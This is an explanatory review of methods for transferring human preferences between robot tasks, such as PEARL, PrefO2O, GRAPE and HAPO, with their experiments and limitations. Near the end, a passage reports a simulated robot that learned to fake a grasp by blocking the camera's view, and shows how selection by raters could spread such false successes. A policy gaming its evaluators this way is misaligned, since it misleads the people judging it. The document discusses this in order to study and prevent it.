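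Pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, with 6,000 for each of the 25 variations of the ten arm tasks. Wang and colleagues put the number at roughly ten thousand, which is far too low. A program answered the comparisons using known rewards. At three to five seconds per comparison, the pace of the raters hired by Christiano and colleagues, people would need between 1,250 and 2,100 hours to answer them. Pretraining therefore makes sense only for an engineer who expects many new tasks or already has the data.

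### Copying labels by matching runs

In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) try to do without judgements on the target task by matching runs of the source task to runs of the target task and copying the source task's preference labels across.

Comparing a source run directly with a target run can be misleading, because the same number may describe a button in one task and a window in the other. PEARL therefore compares distances *within* each task. If two source runs are far apart, they should match two target runs that are also far apart. The technique is a form of *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It chooses the shares T_ij, which state how much of source run xᵢ is matched to target run yⱼ, to minimise

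$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left|d_s(x_i,x_{i'})-d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\right|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

where d_s and d_t are the distances in the source and target tasks. All runs in a task have equal weight, and the shares add up to 1. To label a target pair, the method adds up the old labels z, giving more weight to source pairs that match it well:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'})=\sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i}T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

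It then rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds them, which gives each pair a definite label.

### An example with two runs in each task

Suppose a rater has compared a steady walk with a stumbling one in the source task and preferred the steady one. These two walks are 3 units apart. The target task has two unlabelled walks, y₁ and y₂, which are 2 units apart.

| Match | Cost | Copied label |
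|---|---|---|
| Steady with y₁, stumbling with y₂ | 0.5 | y₁ is better |
| Steady with y₂, stumbling with y₁ | 0.5 | y₂ is better |
| Every walk split evenly | 3.5 | None |

The two best matches fit equally well but give opposite labels, because the single distance in each task can't distinguish the steady walk from the stumbling one. Liu and colleagues' algorithm starts from the even split and stays there in this example, so it produces no usable label.

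More runs can resolve this. In their Meta-World tests, Liu and colleagues used four source runs, two from a good policy and two from a random one. They also sorted the target runs into two clusters and drew two from each. Suppose that in both tasks the good runs are 1 unit apart, the random runs are 4 units apart, and every good run is 5 units from every random run. The mismatch in distances is 0 when good runs are matched with good runs, and 2.25 when they are matched with random ones. All four labels that compare a good run with a random one are correct. The method still can't rank the two good runs, because swapping them doesn't change any distance.

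This works only if the good runs are the more similar pair in both tasks. If the target Ant stands still whenever it fails, its failures may be more alike than its successes, in which case the closest match will reverse all four labels. The distances between runs are also the same in a set of runs and its mirror image, so if the Ant walks north and south equally well, the method can't determine which direction the new rater wants.

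### How accurate the copied labels are

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of source and target task. They checked the copied labels against the known target reward and found between 63% and 87% of them correct, averaging 75%. In a test on two of the combinations, using 16 source runs instead of four made almost no difference.

To limit the damage from wrong labels, the reward model predicts a bell curve for each reward instead of a single number, with the curve's width representing the model's uncertainty. Policies trained this way succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, compared with 71% when an ordinary reward model learned from the copied labels and 84% when it learned from correct ones. Results varied widely, however. When labels from pressing a button were used for closing a door, the average success rate was also 78%, but the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points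 across five training runs.

The tests also benefited from earlier training on the target task. For the Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues took their unlabelled recordings of the target task from PEBBLE's training, which had used between 2,000 and 8,000 simulated judgements of that task. The recordings therefore probably contained a good deal of successful behaviour. A robot facing a new task wouldn't have such recordings.

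Labels tended to be less accurate when the tasks were less similar. Across the ten combinations, the correlation between label accuracy and one measure of the distance between tasks was −0.67. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PEARL does worse when tasks differ substantially, and give a set of locomotion tasks as an example.

### Matching differences between runs

PrefO2O, the method of Wang and colleagues, also copies labels by optimal transport, but first converts the runs into a form in which different tasks are easier to compare. A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers, z. The network has a separate input layer for each task, so robots with different numbers of joints can share the rest of it. For each pair of runs, the method then takes the difference:

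$$\Delta z = z_A-z_B$$

Features common to both runs, such as the position of a window, should mostly cancel out. The remaining difference might be that run A reached the window sooner, and speed could also matter when the arm has to reach a drawer.

A second network compresses each difference into a shorter code and learns to reconstruct the difference from it. During training, codes from all the source tasks must have similar averages and spreads, and must predict which run the rater preferred. The codes should therefore contain what matters to raters but little about which task a pair came from. The researchers call the space of these codes the *latent preference space*. The same comparisons train a reward model to score single runs from z.

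The algorithm starts the target task with this reward model. As the policy produces new runs, the algorithm pairs them and matches their codes to the stored codes from the source tasks. It then takes a weighted vote among the labels of the matched source pairs, with closer matches counting more, and uses the winning label as the target pair's pseudo-label.

Some pseudo-labels are more reliable than others, so each has a confidence weight:

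$$w = w_{\text{match}}\; e^{-D/\bar D}$$

Here w_match is the winning label's share of the vote, D is the error in reconstructing the target pair's difference, and D̄ is the average error for source pairs. Suppose 70% of the vote goes to the first run, 20% to the second and 10% to a tie. The weight is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26 if D equals D̄, but only 0.035 if D is three times D̄, so an unfamiliar pair has little influence on the reward. The algorithm also starts with batches in which only 20% of the pairs are unfamiliar and raises that share as training continues.

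In principle, mirror images are still a problem, because reversing every pair of runs can make every label wrong without changing the distances between codes. Reversing the order of two runs reverses the sign of their difference, and the distances stay the same if the codes also only change sign. This doesn't seem to have happened much in the experiments. Policies trained on pseudo-labels without the transferred reward model learned slowly at first but caught up later on several tasks.

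### What 100 labels per source task achieved

Wang and colleagues asked graduate students and staff to compare 100 pairs of runs for each source task, and collected no human judgements on the target task. In the standard Meta-World tests, each target had three source tasks, so the method used 300 human labels. They tested seven arm tasks and one walking task, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

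The pseudo-labels were checked for accuracy against the answers of a program that knew the target reward. A bar chart shows the results, but the text doesn't state the percentages. When source and target used the same robot, PrefO2O's labels were more accurate on all three benchmarks than those from an adapted version of PEARL or from a vision-language model that judged images of the runs. The few-shot method of Hejna and Sadigh did poorly, even with 100 human labels from the target task. But it was given the same small source datasets as PrefO2O, instead of the 1.5 million comparisons used in its original version.

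PrefO2O also matched or beat policies trained on correct target labels or on the true reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining, which the other policies lacked. The result therefore doesn't show that pseudo-labels are as good as correct ones. Testing that would require training the same pretrained networks on correct target labels.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the latent preference space most consistently made learning slower, worse and more variable. The confidence weights and the gradual introduction of unfamiliar pairs made little difference on the easier arm tasks, but helped more with stacking cubes and with walking, where the source tasks contained few examples of the behaviour that mattered most. The walking policy, for example, used preferences about standing and running.

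PrefO2O's results fell by 5 to 15 percentage points in transfer between two benchmarks with different robots. In the same test, the labels from PEARL and the vision-language model became far less accurate. Wang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical arm. With PrefO2O, the arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. Each task had only ten trials, but the difference is large.

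Wang and colleagues compared the codes with measurable features of the runs to find out which preferences had transferred. Preferred runs tended to approach the object faster and more directly. They also tended to be smoother, though this relationship was weaker. These qualities are useful in almost any task that involves reaching for an object, so the experiments are good evidence that a preference for efficient movement can transfer, but weaker evidence about goals specific to the new task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work when the new preferences depend on something absent from all the source tasks.

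### Labelling styles without ranking them

A person may want a robot to behave differently on different occasions, such as grasping a mug low one day and high the next. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, train policies that take such requests as commands. Their labels identify the style of a demonstration but don't rank the styles.

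A policy that has learned to follow these commands on source tasks tends to stop following them when it trains on a new task without style labels. The new demonstrations show how to do the task, but nothing in them connects a movement with a command. Hong and colleagues' remedy is to have the model label the demonstrations itself:

1. On labelled source demonstrations, one model learns both to act in a requested style and to recognise the style of a demonstration.
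2. A frozen copy of the model labels the target demonstrations.
3. A second copy trains on those demonstrations with the labels attached as commands.

The simulation experiments tested five preferences with two options each. For each preference, the source data covered eight tasks, with 100 labelled demonstrations of each option per task. The target task had 100 unlabelled demonstrations, 50 of each option.

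| Preference | Styles recognised correctly | Commands followed, no target labels | Commands followed, self-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of grasp | 100% | 59% | 90% |
| Height of release | 100% | 53% | 81% |
| Distance from an obstacle | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| Direction of grasp | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Placement of the object | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

The abstract gives the last average as 84.8%, but the paper's results give 83.8%, which is the correct average of the five results. A policy that ignored the command would still match it about half the time, so the policies without target labels did little better than chance. Correct labels don't guarantee full control, since every label for release height was right but the policy followed that command only 81% of the time.

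Hong and colleagues looked more closely at grasp height and placement. Before training on the target task, the source policy followed 88% and 80% of commands, but it completed the task less often than the final policy. Training on unlabelled target demonstrations lowered command following to 50% and 52%. With self-made labels it was 90% and 83%, and with correct labels for all 100 demonstrations it was 96% and 98%. Training on just ten correctly labelled demonstrations, without the other 90, gave 86% and 75%, so labelling a few demonstrations by hand is a serious alternative.

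They also tested the method on a real robot. In one test, the robot learned to stay close to or far from an obstacle while carrying objects, then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. In another, it transferred a choice between direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards. With self-made labels, the robot followed the command in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 without target labels.

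The method needs target demonstrations that already contain the styles people will ask for. It handles only a fixed list of styles and can't produce one that appears in neither the source nor the target data. Rejection sampling has a similar limit. For the Ant, a recogniser trained on earlier tasks could replace the rater and select the careful walks, but only if the policy sometimes produces them.

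### When old preferences mislead

Old preferences can also make a policy worse than it would have been without them, which is called *negative transfer*. The same motion may be good in one task and bad in the next. Pulling a handle, for example, helps open a drawer but not close it.

Suppose the old raters wanted the Ant to walk north and smoothly, and cared more about the heading. The new rater wants it to walk south, also smoothly. The old preferences then give the right label when two walks have the same heading and the wrong label when the headings are opposite. If half of the pairs are of each kind, 50% of the labels are correct, the same as with random guesses. But the reward model would learn nothing from random guesses, while from these labels it would learn to prefer smooth walks to the north.

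PrefO2O's confidence weights wouldn't reveal the problem, because they measure whether the matched old labels agree and whether the new pair resembles earlier pairs. A pair with opposite headings could score highly on both, because the old raters had seen many such pairs and always preferred the walk to the north.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a reward model can fail when a feature changes its meaning. The researchers trained reward models on two simulated tasks, pushing an object and pushing it past a wall. In the first task, the preferred runs always had a blue background and the others a grey one, and in the second the colours were reversed. They then tested the models with the colours swapped within each task. Models trained on one task at a time picked the better run in only 23% and 11%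 of pairs, and a model trained on both tasks did so in 37% and 23%, so the models usually preferred the worse run. The experiment used a deliberately misleading background and did not change the goal, but a heading that was good in the old task and bad in the new one could mislead a reward model in the same way.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a reward model on 6,000 comparisons from three tasks and tested it on a fourth, which was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The model chose the better run in 54.7% of pairs. It reached only 57.7% on the most similar source task, which was the same job with a wall in the way, so its poor result on the new task may be partly because the reward was hard to learn.

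They address this by asking for a reason with each choice, such as "because the cube is larger". The model represents the run and the reason as vectors and splits the run's vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the reason's. Training encourages the model to explain the choice with the parallel part. Adding reasons raised accuracy on the fourth task to between 63% and 66%. In the test with swapped backgrounds, the better of two versions reached 79% and 90%. A program supplied all the choices and reasons, and people's reasons may be less consistent. For the Ant, a reason such as "because it walks more smoothly" could help transfer the preference for smoothness without also transferring the old heading.

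There is less evidence of negative transfer in ordinary tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward from scratch would work better if the new task were very different from the old ones. In their door-closing test with human answers, the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, although the arm could close the door by slamming into it. Negative transfer is clearer for human demonstrations than for preferences. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods of learning from such demonstrations often did worse than training on robot data alone.

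The tests of PEARL and PrefO2O didn't include pairs of directly opposite tasks, such as opening and closing the same drawer, so their good average results don't show how well the methods would work when the goal is reversed.

### Checking old preferences with a few new ones

A few new judgements can reveal a reversal. Suppose a rater agrees with 80% of the copied labels if the transfer has worked and with 20% if it has reversed the goal. With nine comparisons, a majority vote identifies the right case 98% of the time. The two behaviours in each pair must differ in the feature in question, so for the Ant's heading the rater should compare walks in opposite directions. A random mixture of pairs could hide the reversal, as in the example with 50% correct labels.

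New judgements can also improve the result directly. On a window-opening task, Liu and colleagues combined 5 correct labels with 95 copied ones, and their policy did better than one trained with an ordinary reward model on 100 correct labels. *Grana* (2026) transfers a reward model for toy-airplane assembly from one robot to another, using ten labelled runs from the new robot. The transferred model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 9 had a typical error of 0.45, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative.

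## How well does it work on robots and with real people?

### The experiments of 2019

Jing and colleagues tested four transfers in a simulator, with a program as the rater throughout.

| Robot | Source task | Target task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Climb either of two peaks | Climb one chosen peak | A PPO policy trained on the target cost |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | Reach either of two targets | Reach the point midway between them | A PPO policy trained on the target cost |
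| Half-Cheetah | Run forward or backward | Run backward | MAML and two simpler baselines |
| Ant | Walk in any direction | Walk in one direction | MAML and two simpler baselines |

The result mentioned earlier, near-expert scores within four to six rounds, comes from MountainCar and Reacher.

Jing and colleagues compared their selection method with MAML, the meta-learning algorithm that Hejna and Sadigh later used for reward models. Here MAML prepared a policy to adapt to the true target cost in a few training steps, while the selection method received only the program's selections. The simpler baselines were a policy pretrained by behaviour cloning and then fine-tuned, and one trained from random starting parameters. Selection did about as well as MAML on both robots, although it could take more rounds on the Ant. The researchers counted one round of selection as one gradient step of MAML,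 but a round includes a whole phase of adversarial training and a batch of judgements, so the comparison is a poor measure of computing time.

Jing and colleagues report that fewer than ten rounds of fewer than 100 queries each were enough. That could still mean almost 900 judgements. If each query shows one Ant run of 1,000 steps, which lasts 50 seconds at normal speed, a person would need about 12 hours to watch all the runs.

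### What average return cannot show

The measure of success in these experiments is average return on the target task. It shows whether the policy can do the new task, since an Ant that still walked the wrong way half the time would score poorly. But very different distributions of returns can have the same average.

In the three-gait example, the target costs are 0.69 for a fast walk, 1.20 for a medium one and 1.61 for a slow one. The target policy uses these gaits 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its average cost is 1.03. A policy that walks fast 63% of the time and slowly 37% of the time has the same average, although it never walks at medium speed. A policy that always walks fast averages 0.69, a better score than the target policy's.

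Matching the score of a PPO policy also doesn't show that the final policy follows the target distribution, because the PPO policy itself may not follow it. The researchers could have tested this directly by recording many runs of the final policy and counting how often each kind of behaviour occurred. They inferred that the method had learned the target cost because policies trained on the learned cost performed well, but left a quantitative evaluation of that cost to future work.

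### People who score a policy while it learns

More recent experiments have used people as raters, usually to guide a policy on the task it is already learning. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used scores from 50 people who had watched agents learn three simulated visual games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Each person scored the agents continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each of the other games. The agents also received a reward from the game when they succeeded.

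The scores came from an earlier study of a method called GUIDE, which fits a reward model to the scores and continues training with it after the person leaves. This assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing at the start and at the end. Ji and Chen found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on but later expecting the agent to pursue the goal.

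They therefore convert the scores into comparisons:

1. The algorithm takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds.
2. It compares all 45 pairs of clips within that window and prefers the clip with the higher score.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, it records a tie.
4. It fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons from each person.

Suppose a person scores exploration at 0.6 in the first minute and 0.1 in the ninth. Comparing those two minutes would make the earlier exploration look better, but comparisons within a few seconds are largely unaffected. Carelessness could also explain why similar clips get different scores. However, performance fell when the researchers removed the five-second limit on comparisons, which suggests that changing standards were at least part of the problem.

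With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the comparisons led to better policies than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the policies were slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding treasure. Ji and Chen then averaged the votes of all 50 reward models on each pair and trained a new reward model on the averages. This gave the best results overall, and in finding treasure and hide and seek it even beat a reward written by experts. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one dataset worked better for bowling but worse for the two harder games.

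For the Ant, this suggests asking raters to choose among walks from the same batch instead of relying on a standard that has to last several rounds. It doesn't show that the raters' choices would transfer a policy to a new task, because the agents kept playing the same game.

### People who take over a robot arm

A person supervising a physical robot can also show a preference by taking control. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. When the arm began to do something unsafe or unhelpful, an operator corrected it with a hand-held controller. The algorithm treated the operator's action as preferred to the one the policy had proposed in the same state.

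An old correction shouldn't influence the policy forever, since the policy may since have found something better. Mo and colleagues therefore give each correction a weight with the target value

$$\beta(s)=\sigma\left(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where Q is the estimated future reward and a_policy is a fresh action from the current policy. The weight is 0.73 if the human action is worth one unit more, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.27 if the policy's action is worth one unit more. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero. The policy then moves towards the human action and away from the rejected one, in proportion to the weight. At the same time, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it on a reward of 1 for success, which an image classifier detects.

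Without help after training, the arm pressed the bell in 100% of trials, pushed the ball successfully in 70% and moved the sandbag in 68%. The best of five other methods for using interventions achieved 100%, 46% and 66%, so the advantage in final success is large only for the ball.

The bell task shows how much the environment's reward contributed. Success fell to 34% without the reinforcement-learning part of the policy update, and was 76% when that part was kept but every correction had a constant weight of 0.5. HACO, one of the five other methods, doesn't use the environment's reward, and succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of trials on the three tasks. In Jing and colleagues' scheme, the raters' selections are the only information about the target. Selections might still be enough, because an operator who takes over mainly reveals what goes wrong, whereas a rater who keeps a whole run also shows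 what success looks like.

Inexact corrections can still be useful. In another test on the sandbag task, the operator only moved the arm away from unsafe regions, without bringing it closer to the goal. The method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of the strongest alternative, which partly imitates the operator, fell from 66% to 30%. Mo and colleagues started with successful demonstrations and a nearly random policy, so nothing carried over from a source policy.

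### Tuning pretrained policies with automatic rankings

Work on large pretrained robot policies is closer to task transfer. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. OpenVLA, with seven billion parameters, is a common starting point. It has learned broad skills from many demonstrations, but it often fails with new objects or in new surroundings.

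Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, tuned OpenVLA on pairs of whole runs. Their method doesn't need a separate reward model. Korbak and colleagues' formula gives the best policy for a known reward, and rearranging it gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

$$r(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$$

Here π_ref is the policy before tuning and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving it. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model makes the Z terms cancel, which leaves

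$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_2)}\right)$$

*Direct preference optimisation* adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce the preferred run and half as likely to produce the other, the formula with β = 1 gives the preference a probability of 0.8. The dynamics cancel in each ratio of a run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, as they do in rejection sampling.

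Zhang and colleagues considered human ranking too slow and expensive, so they had a program rank the runs. A language model wrote cost functions for each stage of a task, such as grasping an object and then moving it. The program scored each run on these costs, whether it succeeded, and how likely the policy was to produce it. The likelihood term favours common behaviours, whereas the density-ratio rule makes a rater keep them less often. Even so, the success rate in simulation was 43.1% with the term and 38.6% without it.

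For the real robot, the researchers first fine-tuned OpenVLA on 320 demonstrations. They then ran 15 tasks five times each and paired the best and worst run of each task, which gave only 15 pairs for preference training. In 300 trials on 30 tasks, many with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions, the policy trained on these pairs succeeded 50.3% of the time. The policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded 32.3% of the time, and the one trained with preferences on single steps 39.3%.

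Changing the cost functions also changed the robot's style. A version tuned for safety collided with objects in 30% of real trials, compared with 53% before tuning. A version tuned for efficiency needed fewer steps but collided slightly more often than the original, in 58% of trials. In simulation, repeating the procedure helped little after the first round, with success rates of 43.1%, 44.8% and 44.9% after one, two and three rounds. No person ranked any of these runs, so the results show that preference tuning can adapt a real robot, but they don't show that human preferences would have the same effect.

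### Tuning pretrained policies with human corrections

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback from real people. Its method, HAPO, starts with an OpenVLA policy trained on demonstrations. An operator watches the policy run and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The algorithm labels the ten steps before each takeover as bad and all other steps, including the operator's corrections, as good.

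This is close to keep-or-discard feedback, but for single actions. Xia and colleagues avoided pairs because a physical robot can't easily return to the same situation and try a second action. Each action *a* in response to an observation *o* has the score

$$r=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

Training raises the scores of good actions and lowers those of bad actions, relative to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies. It gives extra weight to good actions the policy predicts badly and to bad actions it would still choose.

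On a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations and then 20 runs with corrections. They tested each policy in 20 trials per condition:

| Condition | Before tuning | Imitating the corrections | GRAPE's training method | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 65% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Stick in other positions | 25% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
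| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Stick of another colour | 25% | 25% | 45% | 55% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only two trials, so no single row is convincing evidence that HAPO is better than GRAPE's training method. HAPO's improvement over the original policy is clearer.

A policy that adapts to a new situation may forget the old one. In simulation, Xia and colleagues tuned policies for changed positions, backgrounds or textures, mixing in 20 demonstrations of the original task. Average success on the original tasks rose from 39.3% to 45.3% with HAPO but fell to 30.7% when the policy only imitated the data. The penalty for moving away from the old policy probably helped. *FDPP* (2025) found the same benefit for *diffusion policies*, which produce a movement by gradually removing random noise. With a suitable penalty weight, the policy learned the new preference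 and could still do its original task.

HAPO's transfers change a task's appearance or layout but not its goal. They are evidence that a few human corrections can adapt a working policy, but weaker evidence about a change like the Ant's.

### Errors that programs make on purpose

A simulated rater can also be programmed to make mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a standard set of such errors to feedback on single clips. In the harsher setting, the rater reverses 20% of its answers, skips 25% of the queries, gives more weight to the end of a clip and answers less consistently when the clip's quality is close to the rater's threshold.

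Reversing answers at random weakens selection but doesn't change its direction. Suppose a rater would keep a good walk 95% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time. If 20% of the answers are reversed, these rates become 77% and 23%. One round then multiplies the odds of the good walk by 3.3 instead of 19, so the transfer takes longer. Algorithms can also tolerate such errors by design. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) report in *RoDiF* that their method for tuning diffusion policies still performed well when 30% of the preference labels were wrong.

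People's errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models raters whose mistakes depend on what the runs look like, such as how similar two runs are. If raters often mistake slow walks for steady ones, collecting more answers won't correct the error, and repeated selection will make slow walks more common. The paper leaves measuring how often non-experts make such mistakes to future user studies.

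### What studies with people have measured

Training on ratings from people instead of programs sometimes seems to make little difference. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated runs. They often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, which a program that rated runs only by return would not do. Yet the policies trained on human ratings performed only slightly differently from those trained on simulated ratings.

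In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a guide for unclear cases. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated rater that followed the reward would have made the opposite choice. Seeing the rewards probably made the volunteers answer more like a simulated rater, so people who don't see them might disagree with the reward more often.

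Researchers also tend to tell participants what to prefer, because they need a known reward to measure mistakes against. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten reinforcement-learning experts a measure to judge by and a tiebreaker for close cases. This can show how accurately experts apply a rule, but not how they would judge a walk by their own taste.

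Instructions can also change how well people fit the mathematical model. The Bradley–Terry model, as used so far, assumes people compare the total reward within each clip. An alternative assumes they compare *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge by one or the other before they compared 50 pairs of clips. When the algorithm also assumed regret, rewards learned from people trained in regret produced near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from an untrained group. Training people to compare total reward gave relatively poor results. These findings fit the virtual dog experiment, where people seemed to judge actions against what the dog usually did.

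Fatigue is harder to assess from these studies because participants worked only briefly. The *CRED* user study had 25 participants answer six queries per task and left out one comparison method to avoid tiring them. The ten experts worked with each of two interfaces for 21 minutes, in three-minute rounds. Neither study can show how reliable a rater would be after several hours of rating.

### Behaviour that only looks right

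Even a careful, well-rested rater can be wrong if the recording is misleading. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an article about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

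Selection can cause the same failure without a learned reward. Suppose 2% of a source policy's runs end in a real grasp and 6% end in a false grasp that looks identical on camera. If raters keep both and discard everything else, three quarters of the kept runs are false grasps. Further rounds don't change this share, and the loop would soon stop because the raters would discard almost nothing.

Asking more people doesn't help if they all watch the same recording. The voting in *Pref-GUIDE* reduces errors that differ from person to person, but everyone who sees this camera angle makes the same mistake. A second camera would help, as would a task that shows whether the gripper is holding the object, such as lifting it. OpenAI gives the gripper as an example and doesn't say how often such behaviour occurs.

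### Which parts of the scheme people have tested

The general idea of adapting a working policy with human feedback has the best support. Xia and colleagues did this on a physical arm, using labels that marked actions as good or bad. They also repeated this on simulated tasks, updating the policy after every 20 runs, and the policy kept succeeding more often while the operator intervened less. But in the robot experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues, nobody judged the policy's behaviour on the target task.

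Jing and colleagues propose that people keep or discard whole runs to move a policy from one task to another, but none of these studies had people do this. The method's adversarial retraining and the cost function it learns therefore remain untested on runs that people selected. It is also unknown whether people would be comfortable with the cap on discards, which could force them to keep walks in the wrong direction.

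The acceptance probability is the least tested part, but a simple experiment could test it. Researchers could show people a batch of runs from each of the two source policies in the earlier three-gait example, which walk fast in 60% and 30% of their runs, and ask them to keep runs that match the target mixture. If people follow the density-ratio rule, they should be twice as likely to keep a given fast walk in the second batch, whereas if their taste is fixed, they should be equally likely to keep it in either batch.
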